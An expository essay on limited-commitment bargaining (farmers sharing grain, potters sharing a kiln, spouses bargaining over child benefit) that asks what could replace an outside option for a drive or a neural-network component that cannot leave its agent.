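# What counts as an outside option for a component that cannot leave its agent

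## What does an outside option do in a bargain that nobody enforces?

In economics, an outside option is what a party to a relationship gets by ending it and going elsewhere. An employee's outside option may be another job, and a tenant's may be another flat. Outside options matter a good deal in agreements that no court or police force enforces, because such an agreement lasts only while every party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists call this limited commitment. It applies to villagers who feed each other after crop failures, governments that help each other through currency crises, and firms and workers whose understanding about pay goes well beyond the written contract.

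We can also apply this reasoning within a single agent. If we treat a person, an animal or a neural network as a collection of parts with competing interests, we can ask what terms the parts would settle on and what would hold them to those terms. But a part cannot leave the agent. To see how much that matters, we need to know exactly what the ability to leave contributes in an ordinary bargain, which an example with two farmers can show.

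### Two farmers

The two farmers live side by side. Each season one of them, with equal chance, harvests 1 unit of grain and the other harvests nothing. Grain does not keep until the next season. A farmer who eats c units gets a benefit of √c, so a whole harvest is worth 1 to him and half a harvest about 0.707. The square root reflects that the first mouthfuls of food matter more than the last.

A farmer who lives alone eats 1 unit in half of the seasons and nothing in the other half, for an average benefit of 0.5. If the lucky farmer always gives half to the other, each gets a benefit of 0.707 every season. The giver loses 0.293 and the receiver gains 0.707. Over the years each farmer gives and receives about equally often, so both can see that the arrangement benefits them, even if they feel no affection for each other.

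At harvest time, the lucky farmer has the whole unit in his barn. Sharing means giving some of it up now for a benefit in later seasons, so he has a reason to walk away. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, finds the same temptation among neighbours, relatives, governments and employers who have good luck. The unlucky farmer has no such reason to leave, since he is about to receive something.

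### How patient the farmers must be

Whether the lucky farmer shares depends on how much he cares about later seasons. His patience, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to the next season relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a benefit next season counts for 0.9 times as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit two seasons away counts for 0.81 times as much. A chance that the arrangement will end works like a lower δ, as Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) point out in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*.

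The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1−δ). Multiplying every total by (1−δ) therefore turns it into an average per season, in which the present season has weight (1−δ) and the whole future has weight δ. Under equal sharing that average is simply √½. A lucky farmer who breaks the deal eats 1 now, and from then on his neighbour gives him nothing. Write v for what he gets per season, on average, after the deal has failed. This is his fallback payoff. Equal sharing survives if

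(1−δ)·1 + δv ≤ √½.

This is the participation constraint: keeping the deal must be worth at least as much to a party as breaking it and then living on the fallback payoff. Collecting the terms in δ gives 1 − √½ ≤ δ(1−v), and so

δ ≥ (1−√½)/(1−v).

For a farmer who would live alone, v is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.293/0.5, or 0.586. The constraint can also be written as (1−δ)(1−√½) ≤ δ(√½−v). The left side is the 0.293 he gains today by keeping everything, weighted by 1−δ. The right side is what he loses in each later season, weighted by δ. That loss is 0.707 minus v, or 0.207 if he lives alone. If his δ is below 0.586, he puts too little weight on the later losses for them to outweigh today's gain.

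The threat behind the constraint is credible, meaning that the neighbour would still want to carry it out when the time came. Once each farmer expects nothing from the other, giving grain away is a loss, so neither has a reason to resume giving unilaterally. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves that living alone is also the worst outcome that can sustain itself in a world like this one. If the farmers can only give or refuse each other grain, no harsher threat is available, so it is enough to check every proposed deal against living alone.

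### When equal sharing fails

When δ = 0.5, which is below the threshold, the lucky farmer gets 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.75 by breaking the deal and only 0.707 from equal sharing, so he keeps his grain. Kocherlakota uses the same numbers in a footnote, in an example without farmers, and concludes that the parties cannot sustain complete sharing, whatever share each one gets.

They can still do a good deal better than living alone. Suppose that the lucky farmer keeps c and gives away the rest, always in the same proportions. Today he gets √c. In a later season he is equally likely to be lucky or unlucky, so he expects ½√c + ½√(1−c). With half the weight on today and half on the future, keeping the deal is worth ¾√c + ¼√(1−c) to him, and this must come to at least 0.75. Multiply by four:

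3√c + √(1−c) ≥ 3.

If x = √c, the second term is √(1−x²). Moving 3x to the other side and squaring gives 1−x² ≥ 9(1−x)². Dividing by (1−x) leaves 1+x ≥ 9(1−x), so x ≥ 0.8 and c ≥ 0.64.

So the lucky farmer must keep at least 0.64, and the other receives at most 0.36. At that split, their meals are worth 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of their shares, so a season is worth 0.7 on average. With half the weight on today's meal and half on later seasons, the deal is worth 0.75 to the lucky farmer, exactly what he would get by breaking it. If he kept only 0.60, the deal would be worth 0.739 to him and he would leave it. If he kept 0.70, the deal would hold, but the average season would be worth only 0.692 to each farmer. The best steady split is therefore 0.64 to 0.36. Without an enforcer, each farmer's average is only slightly below the 0.707 they would get from equal sharing.

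Less patient farmers share less. At δ = 0.25, by the same steps, the lucky farmer keeps 0.92. Some sharing survives at any δ above zero in this example because the unlucky farmer harvests nothing, and a farmer with nothing to eat values the first bit of food so highly. Ligon and colleagues use a slightly different benefit function (the logarithm) for a case in which a household has a one-in-ten chance of a bad season, which halves its income. There, complete sharing needs δ above 0.965, and below 0.855 the households share nothing. Living alone is much less harsh for those households than for the two farmers, so they are harder to keep in a deal.

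### What the fallback payoff does

The threshold formula makes the dependence on v easy to tabulate.

| Fallback payoff v | Least patience δ at which equal sharing survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 |
| 0.25 | 0.391 |
| 0.40 | 0.488 |
| 0.50 (living alone) | 0.586 |
| 0.60 | 0.732 |
| 0.70 | 0.976 |

Once v reaches 0.707, no amount of patience can sustain the deal, because the farmer does just as well without it. A village that shames people who break their word pushes v below 0.5. Ligon and colleagues include such penalties in their model, from social stigma to a reprimand before the village council. If the penalties are large enough, full sharing becomes possible at any level of patience. Kocherlakota reaches a related result by making harvests riskier without changing the best and worst possible harvests, which makes living alone worse and full sharing easier to sustain.

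The value of v limits how much the other parties can ask of any one party. Suppose that one of the two farmers can bind himself to a promise and the other cannot, and that the first offers the second the smallest constant share of the total harvest that the second will accept. The second farmer has most reason to refuse when the whole harvest is his, so the share c must satisfy √c ≥ (1−δ) + δv. With δ = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.55 and the smallest share is 0.30. With v = 0, the smallest share is 0.01. A patient party with nothing to fall back on will accept almost any share, because even a small one is better than what it would get outside the deal.

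A better fallback also gives a party a larger share, provided that its constraint binds, meaning that it is on the edge of leaving. In the earlier case, δ = 0.5 and neither farmer can bind himself. Now one of them also has a cousin in the next valley who would take him in on terms worth 0.55 a season, while his neighbour's fallback is still worth 0.5. If each gives as much in his lucky seasons as his own constraint allows, the farmer with the cousin keeps 0.71 of his harvests and the neighbour keeps 0.67 of his. The average season, which was worth 0.700 to both, is now worth about 0.707 to the farmer with the cousin and 0.679 to his neighbour, even though the farmer never goes to the cousin. With δ = 0.9, two farmers who already share equally can ignore the cousin, because breaking the deal would bring only 0.1 + 0.9·0.55 = 0.595, well short of the 0.707 from keeping it.

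Better fallbacks do not always help everyone. If both farmers have such a cousin and δ is 0.5, the lucky one must keep 0.75 and the average season is worth only 0.682 to each. Because each has a good alternative to staying, neither can promise much. Ligon and colleagues note the same danger in giving villagers a way to store grain. Storage makes living alone more comfortable, which can leave the whole village worse off. It can also help, since a household can hand over some of its stored grain as a bond for its good behaviour.

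### Where the models come from, and how they fare

Three papers are foundational. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who can each walk away at no cost and trade at the going market wage. The agreed wage stays the same until one side would leave, then changes by the smallest amount that prevents it. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that when parties have equal information, they should end up sharing risk completely if they are patient enough. If they are less patient, incomplete sharing is always the best they can do. Ligon and colleagues gave a general rule for computing such agreements and applied it to data.

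Their data came from about a hundred households in three villages in southern India, over six years. In all three villages, limited commitment explained consumption better than complete sharing did, and the model fully accounted for how a household's consumption moved with its income. It predicted levels less well, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The evidence from labour markets is more mixed. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, restate the theory so that wages rise only when the worker's participation constraint binds and fall only when the firm's does, and the lowest wage the worker will accept rises with the outside option. They report that Macis found much of the expected pattern in Italian manufacturing data. A worker who has just had a rise, and so was presumably close to leaving, gets another when unemployment falls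 even a little, while a small increase in unemployment leaves the wage unchanged. But after a wage cut, when the firm's constraint should be the one that binds, small increases in unemployment did not bring further cuts. Evidence from the United States gave less support to the part of the theory about the firm's constraint, and British evidence gave almost none.

Both bodies of work use imperfect measures of the fallback, but each measure refers to something that exists apart from the deal. Ligon and colleagues had records of household income, so they could calculate what a household would live on by itself. Macis used the unemployment rate as a stand-in for a worker's chances elsewhere.

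### A party with no field of its own

A hungry rabbit is at the edge of a meadow, with a fox somewhere nearby. Feeding and hiding both need the rabbit's one body, so any hour it spends on one is lost to the other. Over a day it does some of each, and we naturally describe the result as a compromise between hunger and fear. Here, a component is any part of an agent that we credit with an interest of its own. A drive is a component of a mind that pushes behaviour towards one kind of goal, such as food, rest or safety.

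Neural networks can be described in a similar way. A network that learns several tasks at once usually stores much of what it learns in the same connections, so a change that improves its performance on one task can worsen its performance on another. Some networks contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a routing mechanism that sends each input to only a few of them. The tasks can be described as competing for connections, and the experts as competing for inputs. There is serious doubt about whether a drive or an expert is the kind of thing that could make or break a deal, but we will assume for now that it is.

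Much of the farmers' story then applies to an animal's drives. Circumstances favour different drives at different times, as the weather favours different farmers. When a rabbit has grass in front of it and no fox in sight, its hunger is in the position of the farmer with a good harvest. Hunger could keep the rabbit eating until it is full, or give up some of the time to keeping watch. The early mouthfuls do more for hunger than the late ones, and the same property made sharing worthwhile for the farmers. Nothing inside the rabbit enforces a bargain. The comparison also holds even though the prize is control of a body rather than grain. In a model by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, which Ligon and colleagues show to be closely related to their own, the power to divide a pie passes at random between two political parties, and the party in office corresponds to the farmer with the good harvest.

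Hunger has no obvious counterpart to the farmer's v. A farmer who breaks the deal still has a field that feeds him every other season on average, whatever his neighbour thinks of him, so his v is 0.5. After a failed deal, hunger is still in the same rabbit and relies on the same legs and mouth as fear, so what it gets depends on what fear and every other drive do next. A deal can fail without anyone leaving, so what a party gets by staying without an agreement (its inside option) might serve as v, but we would still need to find its value.

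The outcome depends heavily on v. If v is zero, equal sharing survives even among quite impatient components, with δ as low as 0.293, and a patient component facing a partner that can bind itself may end up with a hundredth of the total. If v is 0.7, almost no equal-sharing deal holds. Picking v for convenience when modelling a mind or a network as a bargain therefore determines much of the result.

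If a deal fails, a component could do four things that might leave it with a payoff of its own. It might seize control of behaviour, as hunger seems to do when a dieter binges, and take what it can while in control. It might do its own job badly or not at all, so that other components lose something they rely on. It might damage shared representations, which are the information or learned features that several components use and none owns. Or it might trigger a breakdown of the whole agent, such as panic or collapse, in which every component does badly, including the one that caused it.

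## Must anyone be able to leave for these models to work?

The two farmers never left their farms. After the lucky one kept his grain, they remained neighbours but gave each other nothing. "Living alone" describes this way of treating each other, which can continue for the rest of their lives. The cousin in the next valley was the only real way out, and most of the arithmetic didn't include him.

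The participation constraint therefore needs a payoff from breaking the deal now and a payoff afterwards, v, but neither has to come from leaving. Thomas and Worrall's worker gets v from another firm, at the market wage, and a farmer gets it from his own field. A party that has to stay gets whatever the others leave it with after the breach, which may be worse than what it would get if everyone stopped cooperating. To find v for such a party, we need to know how badly the others could treat that party and how much of that they would be willing to do.

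### The worst that can follow a breach

Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choices each period. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing its own plan alone. In a perfect equilibrium, this holds whatever has happened before, including a breach, so every threat is credible.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that each party in such a game has a worst perfect equilibrium, and that the others can use it to punish any breach by that party, large or small. If the party refuses to go along with its punishment, the punishment restarts. These simple punishments can sustain any course of play that a perfect equilibrium can, so more elaborate schemes add nothing. We can therefore check a deal by using each party's payoff from its worst equilibrium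 as v in the constraint.

This v can go no lower than the party's minmax payoff, which is what the party gets when the others do their utmost to hurt it and it responds as well as it can. It can respond in this way in every period, so no equilibrium can give it less on average. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) treats this as too obvious to need a proof.

The worst that one farmer can do to the other is give him nothing, which leaves him with the 0.5 a season he gets from living alone, so 0.5 is his minmax payoff. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because neither farmer gains by giving grain to someone who will give none back. Modica (2025) proves in two lines the general result that an equilibrium of a single meeting is still an equilibrium when the parties repeat it forever. Living alone is therefore an equilibrium that gives each farmer the lowest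 payoff possible in any equilibrium, which is why it was enough to check every deal against it. Harvests change from season to season, so the farmers' game does not repeat exactly, but the argument does not require it to. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that simple punishments are also sufficient in a wide class of games with changing circumstances, provided that the parties can pay each other.

### Four payoffs that are easy to confuse

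The farmers' example hides some distinctions, because several different payoffs happen to equal 0.5. In the next example they come apart.

Ada and Ben are potters who share a kiln. When they work together, they earn 100 a day. Ada sells the pots and collects the money each evening, so Ben gets his share only if she gives it to him. Without an agreement, they fire their pots separately, and Ada makes 30 a day and Ben 20. Either can also obstruct the other, for instance by letting the kiln go cold. If Ben obstructs Ada while she carries on as best she can, she makes 10 and he makes 12. If Ada obstructs Ben, she makes 22 and he makes 5. If both obstruct, neither makes anything. Ada could instead take a job in another town at 40 a day, and Ben could take one at 15.

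| Payoff per day | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option: taking the job elsewhere | 40 | 15 |
| Inside option: staying, and firing pots separately | 30 | 20 |
| Disagreement point: where the bargaining formula starts | 30 | 20 |
| Minmax payoff if neither can leave | 10 | 5 |
| Minmax payoff if both can leave at once | 40 | 15 |

The Nash bargaining solution chooses the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here that point is the pair of inside options, 30 for Ada and 20 for Ben, because they would fire pots separately while they argued. If Ada gets x, the product is (x−30)(100−x−20), which is largest at x = 55. Ben then gets 45, and each gains 25. Using their two jobs as the disagreement point would instead give Ada 62.5 and Ben 37.5.

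The last two rows of the table show that Ben can push Ada down to 10 if she cannot leave, but only to 40 if she can, because she would leave rather than accept less.

Ben's threat is credible only if he would carry it out. Obstructing Ada costs him 8 a day, because he would make 20 by getting on with his own pots. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that Ada has kept a whole day's money. Ben is then supposed to obstruct her for 13 days, after which they go back to sharing 55 to 45. If he fails to obstruct on any of those days, they fire their pots separately for good. Carrying out the threat gives Ben an average of 20.4, counted from the first day, and giving up gives him 20, so the threat is credible. It leaves Ada with an average of 21.4, against the 30 she would get if they merely stopped cooperating. If they resume at 40 for Ada and 60 for Ben instead, his larger share makes it worthwhile for him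 to obstruct for 17 days, and her average falls to 15. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient parties lose nothing by restricting themselves to credible threats.

A party that cannot leave may have a fallback well below its inside option, because the others have a reason to leave it worse off than simple non-cooperation would.

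### When does an exit matter?

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that having an alternative does not always strengthen a bargainer. Economists had often used the outside option as the disagreement point in the Nash formula, which treats even a poor alternative as strengthening a bargainer's position. Analysing what bargainers would do offer by offer leads instead to the outside option principle, which says that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would do better by taking it.

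Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains this with the sale of a house. Aruna would sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. They are equally impatient, so they settle on £60,000. Now another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000. She can threaten to accept it, but Mohan knows that she would rather have his £60,000, so he ignores her. If the other buyer offers £65,000, the threat is real, and Mohan has to match the offer but does not have to exceed it. Ada's job at 40 is like the £59,000 offer, since she already gets 55. A job at 60 would bring her 60, whereas the older method, starting from jobs at 60 and 15, would have given her 72.5.

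In the game that Binmore and colleagues analysed, a bargainer could take the outside option only when turning down a proposal. In their experiment, the prediction from strategic analysis performed well against the conventional one. The timing of exit matters for the theory. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, contrasts this game with one by Ponsati and Sákovics, in which both parties can leave in every period. In that second game, the theory guarantees only that each party gets at least its outside option.

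Later evidence supported the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options, the bargainers' patience, the chance that bargaining would end, and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and people with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still shifted in the predicted direction. The principle seems to be a good account of which threats are empty, but a poor guide to the exact shares real people get.

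The principle also seems to contradict the story of the cousin, whose offer raised the farmer's share even though it was worth only 0.55 a season, much less than the 0.70 the farmer got from sharing. The difference is that Mohan and Aruna's deal binds them once they make it, while Ada's does not. At δ = 0.9, if she keeps one day's 100 and then leaves for a job that pays q, she averages 0.1·100 + 0.9q, which is more than 55 whenever q exceeds 50. A job at 52 would not help her if she were bargaining for a binding contract, but without such a contract Ben must leave her with at least 56.8 a day or she will take the 100 and leave. Under limited commitment, then, an exit can matter even when it is worth less than the deal, because a party can take what it can get before leaving.

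### Failing to agree and staying put

In Muthoo's example, Aruna's inside option is living in her house while she haggles over its sale. The more she enjoys living there, the less hurry she is in to sell and the better her price. If both parties' exits are too poor to matter, inside options have the decisive influence on the division. This is a large part of why economists use inside options to study marriages. If one party has a good enough exit, the inside options stop mattering and that exit alone determines the terms.

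Bargaining theory already accounts for payoffs that come from staying, called inside options, which is encouraging for a party that cannot leave. But these payoffs depend partly on how the other parties behave during the dispute, and those parties can choose their behavior to influence the bargain.

Nash took this up in 1953, in a game where the parties choose their threats before they bargain and must carry them out if they fail to agree. A threat is then useful if it hurts the other party more than it hurts its maker. If the potters can pay each other money, Ada gets half of the total plus half of the difference between their disagreement payoffs (hers minus Ben's), and Ben gets the rest. Ada therefore wants that difference to be large, and Ben wants it to be small. If both threaten to carry on with their own pots, the difference is 10. If only Ben threatens obstruction, it is −2, and if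 only Ada does, it is 17. If both do, it is 0. Each does better by threatening obstruction, whatever the other threatens. Both disagreement payoffs are then zero, so they split the 100 equally, and Ada no longer gains from being the better solitary potter.

Neither Ada nor Ben would want to obstruct the other if the talks actually failed. Ada would make 10 if she kept working despite Ben's obstruction and nothing if she obstructed him back. Nash's game works only if something forces the parties to carry out their threats, so it assumes some of the enforcement that limited commitment rules out. In Sákovics's theory, the agreement also depends on how the conflict after a disagreement would end, but the parties reach that agreement through a series of partial agreements that reflect their relative power.

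Ben's 13 days of obstruction have a different weakness. On each of those days the two potters together make 22 instead of the 100 they could make. Both would gain by forgetting the breach and starting again, and if Ada expects that to happen, the punishment no longer deters her.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, by Miller and Watson, models two parties who stay in their relationship even when they disagree. They bargain at the start of every period and then act. If they agree, they choose the plan with the highest joint payoff and use a payment to divide the gain in fixed proportions. If they disagree, no money changes hands, and they play out the period in some way that makes sense for each of them, perhaps a wasteful one, before bargaining again in the next. Miller and Watson cite strikes and lockouts as real examples of parties destroying value while they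 disagree.

To adapt this to the potters, suppose that they fire their pots separately on a day without agreement, and that they divide gains equally. If they fail to agree today, they lose only today's 50, since they will bargain again tomorrow. The constraint then gives Ada 55 and Ben 45 at any level of patience. Now suppose that after a breach by Ada, both expect Ben to obstruct on any day without agreement. The starting point becomes 10 for Ada and 12 for Ben, and the new terms are 49 and 51. Ben would be willing to obstruct on such a day if failing to do so would bring back the old terms, because he would lose 8 for one day to protect an extra 6 on every later day.

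With δ = 0.9, Ada would average 54.1 by keeping the day's money and then living on 49, just under the 55 she gets by being honest. So the deal holds, and neither potter ever spends a day obstructing the other. In Miller and Watson's model, which has no exit, the threat of a permanently worse share keeps Ada honest. This punishment is milder than having the potters fire their pots separately for ever, so Ada has to be more patient for it to work. It requires δ of at least 0.882, whereas 0.643 would be enough with the harsher punishment.

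### Does the theory still predict anything?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the models allow almost any outcome. According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if the parties are patient enough, almost any feasible division that gives each more than its minmax payoff can be an equilibrium. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Maskin shows that the theorem always holds for two players. Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of possible outcomes in such results as "essentially unrestricted". Ada could get anything from about 10 to about 95. If a theory of the rabbit's drives fits both a rabbit that nearly starves and one that hardly ever looks up from the grass, observing the rabbit cannot test it. Trapped parties tend to have low minmax payoffs, so the range of possible deals is widest when nobody can leave.

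Exits reduce this problem but do not remove it. With the two jobs available, Ada's possible share still runs from 40 to 85. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* similarly finds that when a worker asks for a rise after a better offer from elsewhere, the worker and employer can settle on any wage from that offer up to the whole surplus, if both are patient enough. Economists still find models with exits useful, partly because these models add an assumption about which of the possible deals the parties will choose. Ligon and colleagues, for example, assumed that villagers would reach one of the best deals that could hold.

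Less patience also narrows the range, as when it ruled out equal sharing for the less patient farmers. At δ = 0.9, Ada will not hand over so much that she is left with less than 19, even if Ben could hold her to her minmax payoff afterwards. Limits like these predict which outcomes we will not see.

Miller and Watson offer the most ambitious answer. In any game of the kind they study with a finite number of actions, the joint payoff is unique at every level of patience. How the parties divide it can still depend on history, as it did after Ada's breach, but only within definite bounds. This result requires extra assumptions, including one about how bargaining power is distributed, which in their model can greatly affect even the joint payoff. Their preliminary paper covers only two parties, who can transfer to each other something they both value equally. The potters can use money for this,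 but it is much less clear what hunger could transfer to fear.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who claims to derive a particular balance between components merely from their inability to leave each other, but it does not show that the models need an exit. The models do need a reliable account of what happens after a deal fails, and a component's substitute for leaving has to supply one.

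### Four tests for a substitute

Any such substitute must be available to the component alone. In an equilibrium, each party considers what it would get by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. A move that needs someone else's help does not count, because the helper can refuse. If Ada could leave only with Ben's signature, her job at 40 would no longer count and her floor would be 10 again. Two components might be able to threaten a third together, but neither would gain a fallback of its own. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's formula to threats by groups. In its solution, the formula subtracts each party's individual disagreement payoff before dividing the gain, while a group's threat only rules out deals that the whole group would abandon.

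An outside option must also leave the component with a definable payoff, to serve as v. At δ = 0.9, raising v from 10 to 40 raises the least that Ada will accept from 19 to 46. Even when a party can leave, its payoff from leaving may not be settled. Vohra and Ray give an example of three countries that can cooperate to reduce pollution. If the countries are alike and all cooperate on equal terms, each gets 3.46. A country that drops out gets 2.67 if the other two then stop cooperating as well, and 3.50 if they carry on without it, so whether it gains by leaving depends on what the others do next. A component that stays in its agent always faces this difficulty. The component must also still exist after the breach, with the same interest as before, because otherwise v would not be anyone's payoff.

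Next, the substitute must depend on how the component was treated. Modica's short proof shows why. If what the others do tomorrow has no connection with what a party does today, the party does best to take whatever it can get today, and the parties act as they would if they met only once. The same applies to harm that a component inflicts. If the kiln is equally likely to crack whether or not Ben treats Ada fairly, the risk of a crack gives him no reason to be fair. A random event can still pass this test if what the parties do affects whether they face it. Muthoo considers a chance that the housing market will pick up while Aruna and Mohan are still haggling, in which case she would make £3,000 by selling to someone else and he would make £7,000 by buying another house. That chance changes the price they agree on, to about £58,000 if they split the remaining gain equally. It passes the test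 because they can escape the risk by agreeing.

Finally, the threat must be credible. Muthoo describes a thief, Jake, who has stolen a million dollars and meets a corrupt policeman who could report him. In the model, the policeman gets half the money however severe Jake's penalty would be, because he would gain nothing by reporting Jake, and Jake knows it. When a threat is empty, the other parties ignore it, and the fallback is whatever would really happen without an agreement. If Ben could not bring himself to obstruct, Ada's fallback would be the 30 she gets from firing her own pots.

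Some parties make otherwise empty threats credible by ensuring that backing down would harm them. Muthoo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a low offer. The tactic works only if backing down would be harmful enough, and if both sides use it, they may end up in a deadlock neither wanted. A component whose response to bad treatment is fixed in advance, so that it cannot back down, would be in a similar position.

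## What replaces leaving in marriages, forced labour and animal groups?

Parliament relaxed the divorce law of England and Wales in 1857, but fewer than 1,000 couples a year divorced until the First World War, in a population that had reached about 36 million by 1911. Pollak (2007), in *Family Bargaining and Taxes*, cites these figures to show how little the threat of divorce can explain about marriages of the period. Husbands and wives still had to settle who would pay for what and who would do the work at home, so each must have had something other than divorce to fall back on.

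Economists who study marriage and forced labour, and biologists who study animal groups, have had to find replacements for exit. Their answers are a good place to look for what v could be when a component cannot leave.

### Staying together without cooperating

The earliest bargaining models of marriage, from the early 1980s, used divorce as the disagreement point. *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993) used an uncooperative marriage instead. The couple stay together, but each spouse decides alone how much to spend on the part of the household that custom assigns to him or her. She might buy the children's food and clothes while he keeps up the house. Each benefits from what the other provides, but neither gives the other's benefit full weight, so they tend to provide too little.

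This seems a more realistic fallback than divorce for most disputes, even where divorce is easy. Pollak points out that couples are unlikely to threaten divorce over what to watch on television.

The choice of disagreement point affects what we should expect when the state changes which parent it pays. Suppose a couple who cooperate have 100 a week to divide as they like, including a child allowance of 10. If they stopped cooperating but stayed together, he would have 40 and she would have 20, with the allowance going to him. Cooperating therefore gains them 40, and if they split that gain equally, he gets 60 and she gets 40. If the allowance goes to her instead, each would have 30 without cooperation, so an equal split of the gain gives them 50 each.

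A divorce would leave him with 25 and her with 15. She would then have the children and the allowance, whichever parent had received it before. If divorce is the disagreement point, it therefore makes no difference which parent the state pays during the marriage.

| Disagreement point | He receives the allowance | She receives the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative marriage | He gets 60, she gets 40 | He gets 50, she gets 50 |
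| Divorce | He gets 55, she gets 45 | He gets 55, she gets 45 |

In this example, both spouses would rather live in an uncooperative marriage than divorce, so neither can convincingly threaten to leave. The first row therefore applies.

Lundberg and Pollak claim only that paying the mother can change the division. Suppose that even in an uncooperative marriage the father would give her 15 a week for the children's meals. If the allowance of 10 were then paid to her instead of him, he could cut his contribution to 5, and both would have as much money as before. The change matters only if he was giving her less than the allowance before it.

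When only one spouse prefers divorce to an uncooperative marriage, the fallback depends on the law, as Lundberg and Pollak's chapter version, *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, explains. If either spouse can end the marriage alone, the fallback is divorce. If both must consent, it is the uncooperative marriage, because the spouse who prefers to stay can refuse. The first of the four tests likewise requires that a substitute for exit be available to the component alone.

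Finding a spouse's fallback also takes care, because we normally see couples only while they are cooperating. A wife who has no paid job might take one if she divorced. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, therefore argues that bargaining power depends on the wage she could earn, not on her present earnings. For the same reason, we cannot use how much the rabbit eats while the deal holds to work out what hunger would get if the deal failed.

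### What happened when Britain paid mothers

Britain made almost exactly the change in the example. Parents used to receive much of the state's support for children as a tax allowance, which typically reduced the father's tax. Child Benefit is a cash payment that usually goes to the mother. According to the House of Commons Library (1998), it partly replaced the allowances in 1977 and fully replaced them in 1979.

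Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, treated the change as a natural experiment. If couples pool their income and spend it according to shared preferences, it should not matter which parent receives the money. They looked at clothing purchases in the Family Expenditure Survey, since it is usually clear whether a man, a woman or a child will wear an item. They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's when the change took place.

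It is less certain whether the change caused the rise. Hotchkiss (2005), in a paper with the same main title, found that spending on women's clothing also rose relative to men's among childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, reports that when Hotchkiss used these couples as a comparison group, the change in spending on women's clothing relative to men's was not statistically significant. Ward-Batts's study of a wider range of goods supports the original conclusion. She found that families spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant meals, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff, but did not find similar shifts among childless couples.

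If the effect is real, couples do not simply pool their money. The effect would also count against divorce as the disagreement point, provided that the reform did not change what each spouse could expect after a divorce. In Lundberg and Pollak's theoretical comparison it does not, because a divorced mother receives the allowance either way. But the actual reform replaced a tax allowance, which is worth nothing to someone who pays no tax, with cash. This probably improved what a mother with little income of her own could expect after a divorce, so a model based on divorce could also explain the new spending. The child benefit study shows that control over money matters, but it cannot settle which of the two threat points explains the effect.

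A later British reform comes closer to separating them. Tax credits top up the incomes of poorer families. Before April 2003, the state usually paid them with the main earner's wages, normally the man's. After that, it paid the part meant for children to whichever parent was the main carer, and in October 2003 women received 87% of these payments to couples. The reform changed the size of the awards little, and a lone mother could claim support in her own right before and after it. It therefore changed who held the money within a couple much more than what a woman would have if she left.

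In the published version of his paper, Fisher (2015) compared households in the bottom quarter of male take-home pay, which the reform affected most, with those in the middle half. The poorer households began to spend more on toys, games and musical instruments. They spent less on gambling and on maintenance payments, which men typically made for children from an earlier marriage. Fisher found no effects when he tested for them where there had been no reform. The strongest effects were on things the whole family uses, with more spent on the home and less on holidays. In the earlier version, Fisher considers the results consistent with partners who bargain without fully cooperating and who want different things for the household.

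The possibility of leaving may still have played a part. Fisher suggests that a man who thinks the relationship could end will prefer a holiday to home improvements, because he may not be there to enjoy the improvements. American evidence also shows that the option of leaving matters to couples who stay together. Rubalcava and Thomas (2000), in *Family Bargaining and Welfare*, studied a benefit that the state paid only to single women with children. Couples could not receive it, but its level affected how they spent their money. Taken together, the British and American results probably mean that some couples bargain with divorce in mind, while others think about how unpleasant home would be if they stayed together without agreeing.

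### When a spouse breaks the agreement

The Nash formula assumes that the couple will keep whatever agreement they reach. But Lundberg and Pollak (2001) point out in *Efficiency in Marriage* that courts do not enforce agreements about how spouses share things while they are married, so marriage is another case of limited commitment.

Del Boca and Flinn (2012), in *Endogenous Household Interaction*, model this without making anyone leave. In their model, a spouse who cheats on a cooperative agreement gains for one period, and from then on the couple live together uncooperatively. Suppose that the wife in the earlier example gets 40 a week from cooperating. In one week she could keep money meant for the household and end up with 55, but every later week would be worth only 20 to her. She keeps the agreement if

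(1−δ)·55 + δ·20 ≤ 40,

which requires δ of at least 0.43. This is the same participation constraint as before, with the uncooperative marriage supplying v. Some couples in the model cannot reach any fully efficient division, because at least one spouse would do better by cheating.

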